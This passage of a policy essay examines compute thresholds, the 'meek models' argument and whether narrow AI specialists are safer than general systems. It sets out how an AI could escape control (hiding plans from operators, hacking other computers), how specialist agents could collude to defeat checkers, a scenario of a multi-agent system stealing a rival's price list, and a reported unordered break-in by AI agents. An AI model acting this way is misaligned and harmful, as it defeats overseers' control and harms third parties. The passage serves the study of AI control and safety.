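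Both laws also apply only to models with some generality. California's covers "foundation models", which developers train on broad data and design for a wide range of tasks. A system that learned a single dangerous subject from scratch might fall outside the definition however much computation it used. (Other laws, on medical devices for example, could still restrict what people do with it.)

California's heaviest duties also depend on revenue. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). All developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents, but the law defines these narrowly. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports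 that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said the event didn't meet the reporting threshold.

### Large models below the line

The Californian threshold also misses some of the most capable models. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many used far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*.

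backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this really bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring computation, and noted that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers most of the models, not all, so Mythos and Fable may well have used more. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, Nesov estimated, the latest methods might reproduce it with about 10^26. These are guesses, but even the lower figure is about 140 times what the 8-billion-parameter model needs. Anthropic's statement shows that a threshold can miss leading models, and tells us little about what a compact one can do.

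### The "meek models" argument

Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT expect small training budgets to buy a growing share of what large ones buy (summarised in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, *AI*, 2026). They compare two developers who each start with $1,000 and can use the latest methods and chips. One keeps the same budget every year, while the other multiplies its budget by 3.6 each year. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* estimates that better methods make a given amount of computation go 2.8 times as far each year, and that better hardware adds a further factor of 1.4.

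The small developer's effective computation therefore grows 2.8 × 1.4 = 3.9-fold a year, and the big developer's grows 14.1-fold. But each extra unit of computation improves a model less than the one before. In a typical estimate, the avoidable part of a model's loss shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.15), where C is effective computation. After *t* years, the gap between the two models is then proportional to

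3.9^(−0.15t) − 14.1^(−0.15t).

This grows for about three and a half years and then shrinks. After ten years it is less than half its peak.

However, the gap in time keeps growing. In year 10, the small developer has only as much effective computation as the big one had a little after year 5. This delay matters in a contest between attackers and defenders, where a slightly better model may win most of the time, and the researchers name such contests as an exception. But if a certain level of skill is dangerous in itself, the small developer only has to reach that level, which on these assumptions takes it about twice as long as the big one. At the rental price above, $1,000 buys about a thousandth of the training for the 8-billion-parameter model. If the trends held, in about five years the same sum would buy the equivalent of the whole run.

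The trends might not hold. The researchers assume that both developers train on the same kind of data, and they are unsure whether their argument applies to models trained on synthetic data, which include most of the specialists that have beaten larger models so far. Their evidence from commercial models is suggestive but sparse. They conclude that limits on chips won't be enough, and that governments may also need to regulate data, methods and new research. Large companies could use their lead to work out safety procedures before everyone has comparable models.

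### Comparing remedies

No single remedy covers all the ways in which a dangerous compact specialist could reach the wrong person.

| Remedy | A company trains a new 8-billion-parameter base model | Someone privately fine-tunes a downloaded model | Someone steals a finished specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much lower compute thresholds | Covers it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Tests of dangerous ability | Cover it, if the law includes small models | Miss it | Can justify tighter security beforehand |
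| Limits on data and distillation | Weaken some dangerous skills | Help only if the downloaded model lacks the skill | No effect |
| Defence of likely targets | Reduces harm | Reduces harm | Reduces harm |

**Lower thresholds.** *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. The treaty would cover the 8-billion-parameter model, but a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens of text would take 9 × 10^21 operations, just below the lower threshold. The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 processors outside a monitored building. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on 16 H100s would take about three and a half years. Fine-tuning it on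 a billion tokens would take a couple of hours, and millions of people could start from base models they have already downloaded.

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. If the computation needed for a given ability fell sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 5 × 10^23 in three years, which is below the threshold of the proposed ban. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on better training methods partly for this reason. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest lowering the threshold whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less computation than before. The European Commission can already change its threshold without a new law. Each reduction would bring more harmless models under the rules and give the people who check them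 more work.

**Tests of ability** measure what a model can do instead of what went into it. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes one type of test in which novices work through a simulation of an attack's main steps, some with the model and some without, and testers compare their success. A developer decides in advance which results would block a release, and this rule could apply to a model of any size.

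Kaplan's post shows why training measures are a poor substitute. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also scored lower on a general scale of ability (137 against 149). A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first. Kaplan's preferred measures include tests of finished models, such as whether they can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the company.

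Testers can only test models they know about, and they can miss skills they didn't think to look for, as Al Ramiah and colleagues point out. They can also underestimate a model by giving it too few tokens. Anyone who stopped the British hacking test after 10 million tokens would have concluded that no model could finish it. A model that passes may still become dangerous when a user fine-tunes it or connects it to new tools.

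California may soon require more testing of AI systems. In November 2026, expert advisers to the governor recommended independent tests throughout training and use, and said the state should be able to order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The recommendations would also let the state limit recursive self-improvement by capping the computing power a company can devote to having AIs do AI research, as Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. The cap suits AI research because the experiments need many processors. The shutdown power would work on a hosted model but not on the thousands of copies people might have made of a small one.

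**Limits on data and distillation.** Leaving dangerous biology out of the training text makes that knowledge slow to restore, but Moonshot's attempt to do the same with hacking left most of the skill in place. Filtering also fails where a program can generate and check training examples, because a developer then doesn't need a collection of dangerous text. A company can stop customers from collecting a hosted model's answers in bulk to distill it, but not once people have downloaded the model. In 2025 New York's legislature passed a bill that treated a distilled copy of a frontier model as a frontier model if the copy cost more than $5 million to produce. The bill would not have covered the example above, whose base model cost about $1 million.

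**Defending likely targets** is the only one of these remedies that doesn't depend on finding the model or its owner. Anthropic gave Mythos to about 40 large companies before releasing it more widely, so that they could study its abilities and prepare. Companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers request, which protects against a specialist biology model of any size. The British agency found that good practice would have stopped nearly all the recent attacks, which suggests that defences could improve a lot.

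Defence works less well when attackers target people's judgement, because no software update can make people immune to convincing lies. Defences are also slow to reach the organisations that need them most. A bank with a large security team may fix a flaw the day it learns of it, but a small hospital may take months, and an attacker with a copied model can keep searching for hospitals that are still vulnerable.

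## Is narrow superintelligence a safer goal than general superintelligence?

A single narrow superintelligence is probably safer than a general one, because escaping human control takes several different skills and a specialist may have only one of them. The case is much less clear for a large group of specialists that work together, and narrowness does little to prevent deliberate misuse. Buyers also tend to want systems that know more and need less supervision, so developers who prefer the narrow goal may find it hard to keep to.

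### Narrow systems and passive ones

In AI safety writing, a tool answers a request and then stops, while an agent chooses its own steps towards a goal. This distinction is separate from how broad a system's abilities are. The chess engine Stockfish is narrow but has a goal, since it picks the move most likely to win. A general language model that answers a single question is broad but hardly an agent.

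*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into three parts. Intelligence is knowledge and the ability to reason with it, affordances are the actions open to the system, and goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others. They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most disasters caused by loss of control. Narrow training removes part of a system's intelligence in this sense.

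AlphaFold, for example, has none of the abilities an AI would need to avoid a shutdown. Such an AI would have to know that it is a program, guess when its operators might stop it, hide its plans from them, break into another computer and perhaps persuade someone to pay for its electricity.

Bengio and colleagues think developers could deliberately build in such ignorance. They would have a safe general system write training examples for one domain, chosen to exclude hacking and persuasion. The resulting specialist could be superhuman and still be unable to escape by itself. But it might cooperate with other AI systems that have the skills it lacks, or find a way to build a more capable version of itself. Bengio and colleagues therefore consider AI without agency the safest kind. Their main proposal is a general system called "Scientist AI", which would estimate the probability of an answer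 to any question without preferring one outcome to another. It could also check an agent's proposed actions and block any that seemed too likely to cause harm. The checker would have to be at least as capable as the agent, which would be demanding if the agent were a superhuman chemist.

Scientist AI is designed to be passive, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. A short program could ask the questions automatically. For a system that anyone can copy, narrowness may therefore be a more reliable limit than passivity, because a narrow system such as Stockfish could still only play chess if someone ran it in the same loop.

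Narrowness also makes a system's purpose easier to state and test. Software can check 30,000 beam calculations overnight, but nobody could list all the tasks a general assistant ought to handle. Leitão Filho and colleagues, who built the beam calculator Mini-Enedina, want a narrow model to have "bounded competence", which means that it behaves predictably inside its domain and is obviously incompetent outside it. Ideally the model would also recognise and decline questions it can't answer, which they note takes deliberate engineering. Mini-Enedina instead gives incoherent replies to questions about history.

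### What the proponents rely on

In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Anthony Aguirre treats narrowness as one of several acceptable limits on AI. He would forbid only systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He worries least about systems that have just one of these, such as a bot that bids in auctions (autonomous), a small language model (general) or AlphaGo (capable). Systems with two are more useful but riskier, and would need careful management. Aguirre accepts that tools can be dangerous, comparing them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger. In an interview summarised in TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, he said that today's tools mostly "sit there until you ask them to do something". But he concedes that greatly increasing one of the three properties tends to increase the others.

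Karl von Wendt relies almost entirely on narrowness for safety. In the essay *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* (2023), he argues that AlphaFold doesn't need a model of the world that includes itself, so it will never try to protect itself or gain power. An AI with broad understanding might do both, because staying switched on and having more resources help with almost any goal. His argument is convincing for AlphaFold, which learned from protein data, but weaker for specialists such as QED-Nano and SU-01, whose developers started from language models already trained on a great deal of text about people, computers and AI. Von Wendt accepts that many separate specialists may cost more to develop than one general system, and that they would never match a general superintelligence that shared human values. He thinks these drawbacks are worth accepting until somebody knows how to build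 such a superintelligence.

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Microsoft's AI chief, Suleyman (2025), proposed systems for particular problems, with "real restrictions on autonomy" that he didn't specify. He expected these systems to be easier to control than an unlimited superintelligence. His three examples are medicine, clean energy and a personal companion that would help everyone learn, work and cope with daily life. The companion's scope is very broad, so its safety would have to come mainly from the limits on autonomy.

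The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 is less specific. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support, according to the Future of Life Institute, which organised it. By the time of thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, 32,214 people had signed. One signer wrote in Asia Times that the target was "not merely smarter tools" but systems that greatly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A narrow superintelligence falls outside that definition, however autonomous it is. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the actor Stephen Fry says that people can get the most out of AI without superintelligence. The institute's US poll found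 that 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, which shows support for delaying general systems but not necessarily for building narrow ones.

| Proposal | Limit on breadth | Limit on autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow agents (Bengio and colleagues) | Yes | Partly, by restricting actions to the domain |
| Scientist AI (Bengio and colleagues) | No | Yes |
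| Tool AI (Keep The Future Human) | Needed if the system is autonomous and highly capable | Needed if the system is general and highly capable |
| Humanist superintelligence (Suleyman) | Usually | Yes |
| Von Wendt's narrow AI | Yes | Expected to follow from narrowness |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Prohibits only very broad systems | None |

### Pressure towards autonomy

The writer Gwern Branwen made the best-known argument against relying on tools in a 2016 essay, "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs". His argument is partly economic. A tool that recommends share trades has to wait for a person to approve each one, and a rival's agent will trade before the person finishes reading. Approving a thousand trades at one minute each would take a person almost 17 hours. Customers will therefore pay more for a system that acts without asking.

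Branwen also argued that agents become more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose which data to look at, which experiment to run and when to keep thinking. The results for compact specialists support this, since OProver proved noticeably more theorems when it could read the proof checker's error messages and try again.

But OProver is an agent that can only send proofs to a checker and search a library, and giving it more attempts doesn't teach it to do anything else. Branwen's argument is therefore much stronger against passive systems than against narrow ones. Bengio and colleagues similarly think narrow agents might be safe to operate if their abilities are limited enough, especially if their actions are confined to something like driving a car or running a drug-discovery robot.

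### Pressure towards breadth

A different problem with narrowness is that many valuable jobs aren't narrow, including some that sound like a single task. Aguirre gives the example of self-driving cars. A fairly small system can drive passably, but a car that is safe enough to sell needs to understand a lot about the world, such as that a child may be following a ball that rolls into the road.

Medicine is a broader domain still. Suleyman's main example of a domain-specific superintelligence is MAI-DxO, which King and Nori (2025) presented in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*. It runs on general models, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Microsoft takes step toward ‘medical superintelligence’*. Ticong (2025) reports in *Microsoft’s Medical AI Redefines Diagnostics* that Microsoft counts breadth among the system's strengths. MAI-DxO therefore does not support the claim that a superhuman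 diagnostic system would lack the knowledge to do harm elsewhere.

A good doctor also has to persuade people to do things like finish a course of antibiotics or give up smoking, and persuasion is one of the skills that Bengio and colleagues want to leave out. The problem is greater for company strategy, because a useful strategist needs to understand the law, rivals, employees and customers, and to plan years ahead. A system that specialized in strategy would therefore have most of the abilities that make a general system worrying.

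Bengio and colleagues themselves explain that the leading systems are generalists because learning about many subjects helps a model with each of them. General models have already overtaken specialists in much of mathematics and programming. Aguirre suggests a compromise in which developers spend half of a training budget on broad training and half on a few narrow subjects. The resulting system would be superhuman in those subjects and have nearly human general intelligence. It would probably sell well, but it would know enough to understand that it was a program with operators, so its developers could no longer rely on its ignorance of this as a safeguard.

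Suleyman acknowledges that less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely, and that companies and governments would have to coordinate to prevent this. His own company also faces competitive pressure. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) describes the project as part of Microsoft's attempt to catch up in the race to build AGI, although Suleyman rejects the idea of a race.

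### Misuse

Narrowness gives the least protection when the danger comes from the user, who can supply the goal, the plan and the missing skills. The amount of harm then depends on the system's domain. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy* is about far more general systems, but it also lists as a concern a fairly narrow AI that only searches through arrangements of atoms. Making a system passive doesn't solve this either. Bengio and colleagues admit that someone could use their passive system, Scientist AI, to design a biological weapon.

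Von Wendt answers that controlling narrow AI means controlling the people who develop and use it, which he considers difficult but probably possible. Such control is more plausible for a model kept on a company's own computers than for a 4-gigabyte file that a million people have. Aguirre would therefore place strong restrictions on releasing powerful models to the public. For compact systems, the argument that narrow AI is safer depends partly on keeping dangerous specialized models from spreading.

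### A society of specialists

A reader of von Wendt's essay defended it by analogy with stem cells, which can turn into many other kinds of cell but are especially likely to cause cancer. By the reader's count, an adult body therefore keeps only about 200,000 of them among more than 30 trillion cells, and nearly all the others are specialists. But those specialists together make up a person, who is a general agent, which weakens the analogy.

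Something similar could happen with AI. Belova and colleagues plan to combine their small specialists in a "society". Suppose a doctor asks it how to treat a patient whose diabetes has damaged their kidneys.

1. A front-end model, small but trained across all of medicine, works out what the doctor wants and asks about anything unclear.
2. It splits the question and decides the order of work. The kidney specialist has to assess how well the kidneys function before the drug specialist can judge which doses are safe.
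3. The specialists answer, and question each other where their subjects overlap.
4. A verification stage compares the answers, looks for contradictions and checks the result against clinical guidelines. If too much remains uncertain, it refers the case to a human expert.

Developers could add a specialist in a rare disease without retraining the others. Belova and colleagues expect that a society could come ever closer to the breadth of AGI as developers add more specialists. They see this as an advantage, but *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* warns about any machine that can keep adding skills without limit, even one with no feelings or motives. A society of specialists would be designed to add skills in this way.

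Belova and colleagues expect a society of specialists to be easier to inspect than one large model, because its operators could trace a mistake to a particular specialist, a bad division of the work or a failed check. That is a benefit, but they don't list loss of control among the main risks of their approach. The main risks they list are the difficulty of integrating the parts and the overhead of coordinating them.

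A society can carry out a harmful task even when each specialist's part looks harmless. Suppose a company uses a society to win back customers from a rival, and the front-end model's plan includes getting the rival's secret price list. The front-end model sends a programming specialist a request for a script that logs in to a website, and sends a writing specialist a request for a friendly email to one of the rival's employees. Both requests look ordinary, and the specialists complete them well. Tests of the individual specialists would miss the problem because the goal, the plan and the memory of earlier steps are in the front-end model and the records it keeps.

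Testing every combination of specialists isn't practical, because twenty specialists form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and more than a million groups of all sizes. A tester would instead have to examine all the specialists working together on realistic tasks, much as one would test a single general system, and would lose the advantage of a short, stated purpose.

Much therefore depends on who does the planning. If a person divides up the work and decides what to do with the answers, the society is a set of tools. Belova and colleagues want it to work roughly this way, with the system making recommendations and a human approving anything irreversible, such as giving a drug. But they also describe an "AI scientist" that continuously forms hypotheses, runs experiments with laboratory robots and updates its shared memory without human intervention. That version would have the three parts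 of agency that Bengio and colleagues describe: knowledge across many fields, the means to act and a lasting goal.

Aguirre also favours combining limited parts into a system that is general and highly capable as a whole, provided that people make the key decisions and can follow what the parts are doing. He notes that AI systems could communicate more efficiently in a form that people can't read, but he would give up that efficiency so that people can follow them. A company with impatient customers might choose the more efficient form.

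### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, who had imagined small specialists in 2015, developed the most detailed argument that such a collection need not become an agent. In a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he called his model Comprehensive AI Services. A service performs a bounded task, such as translating a book or designing a bridge, with a set amount of time and computing power, and delivers the result. Some services develop new services, so the whole collection could learn to do any task and improve very quickly, although no part of it would have a goal for the whole. It would be somewhat like an economy, which supplies bread, surgery and bridges without having goals of its own.

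Critics, including the AI researcher Richard Ngo, replied that a single agent might work better than a set of services. An agent can use everything it knows at once, whereas services have to pass each other summaries, which may leave out important details. Another objection is that some jobs don't divide into bounded tasks. Running a company for five years, for example, has no natural stopping point before the five years are over, so a service that did it would be an agent.

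People could also use the services to build an agent, since the services include developing new AI systems. Drexler accepted that this might happen, but argued that people would already have very capable services to help keep the agent under control. His model therefore offers time and better tools more than permanent safety. Aguirre, who cites it with approval, thinks modular systems may take more engineering work than a single huge network. He would limit how much computation developers can use for training, partly to make the safer, modular design the more practical one.

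A collection of services could go badly wrong even without becoming an agent. Von Wendt mentions a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which many systems each pursue a local measure of success until nobody understands the world they have produced, and that world breaks down. An advertising system might maximise clicks, a lending system loans and a news system reading time. All of them could work as intended while people became poorer and worse informed.

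Events since 2019 fit Drexler's model only partly. As the critics would have expected, companies have put most of their effort into general models instead of separate services. But they often run those models in large teams on bounded tasks. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem shows how well thousands of agents can pursue one goal, though these were probably copies of a general system rather than specialists.

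### Could specialists collude?

In the price list example, the specialists don't know what they are contributing to. Bengio and colleagues worry about AI agents cooperating more deliberately. If two agents can reach their goals more easily by working together against people's interests, it is rational for them to do so, even if nobody programmed them to cooperate. This applies to narrow agents as well as general ones. A specialist that can't hack might cooperate with one that can, in return for something it does well. Cooperation would be especially easy for copies or improved versions of the same system, because they may have the same goals.

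Drexler regarded collusion as fairly easy to prevent. A plot fails if one participant reports it, so developers can use several checkers with different training, keep them from sharing memories and reward them for exposing each other. Suppose that five systems check every plan, and that each has a 20% chance of going along with a harmful one. If they decide independently, the chance that all five do is

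0.2^5 = 0.00032,

or about 1 in 3,000. If they are copies of one model and always make the same choice, the chance is 20%, and the other four checkers add nothing.

Real specialists would fall in between. Developers often start from the same few open base models, and a teacher model can pass hidden traits to a student that shares its base. A society of specialists built from one base model might therefore be much less diverse than it looks. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 show that AI systems can join in an attack that nobody ordered. But they were large general models, so the incident provides little evidence about specialists that share neither a base model nor a memory.

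### What would settle the dispute?

Relearning tests could address part of this disagreement by measuring how quickly a specialist made from a general language model learns planning, persuasion and hacking. If it learns them almost at once, its narrowness offers little protection. If it learns them no faster than a model that never had those skills, von Wendt's argument would extend well beyond AlphaFold.

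It also matters how much performance narrow systems give up. Researchers could measure this by comparing the best narrow system for a job with the best general one at equal cost, in medicine or engineering as well as in mathematics. If the gap is small, governments and hospitals could insist on narrow systems without losing much, but if it is large, many buyers will choose the general system regardless of safety advice.

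To test the safety of a society of specialists, researchers could build one and give the whole system the same long tasks as a single general model of similar ability. They could count how often each one acquires access it doesn't need, conceals its actions or works around an attempt to stop it. They could then remove the society's shared memory, or let a person do the planning, and see whether the behaviour changes. To test for collusion, they could plant harmful plans and compare how many get past checkers built from the same base model with how many get past checkers built from several different ones.

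Human approval also needs to be tested in ordinary workplaces, because a doctor or engineer who has spent six months with a system that is nearly always right may approve everything it recommends. Testers can plant bad recommendations, and if people miss most of them, the system is effectively making the decisions.

Finally, if a narrow system specialized in AI research could build a general system by itself, a country that allowed only narrow systems would still have to control the research system as strictly as a general superintelligence.
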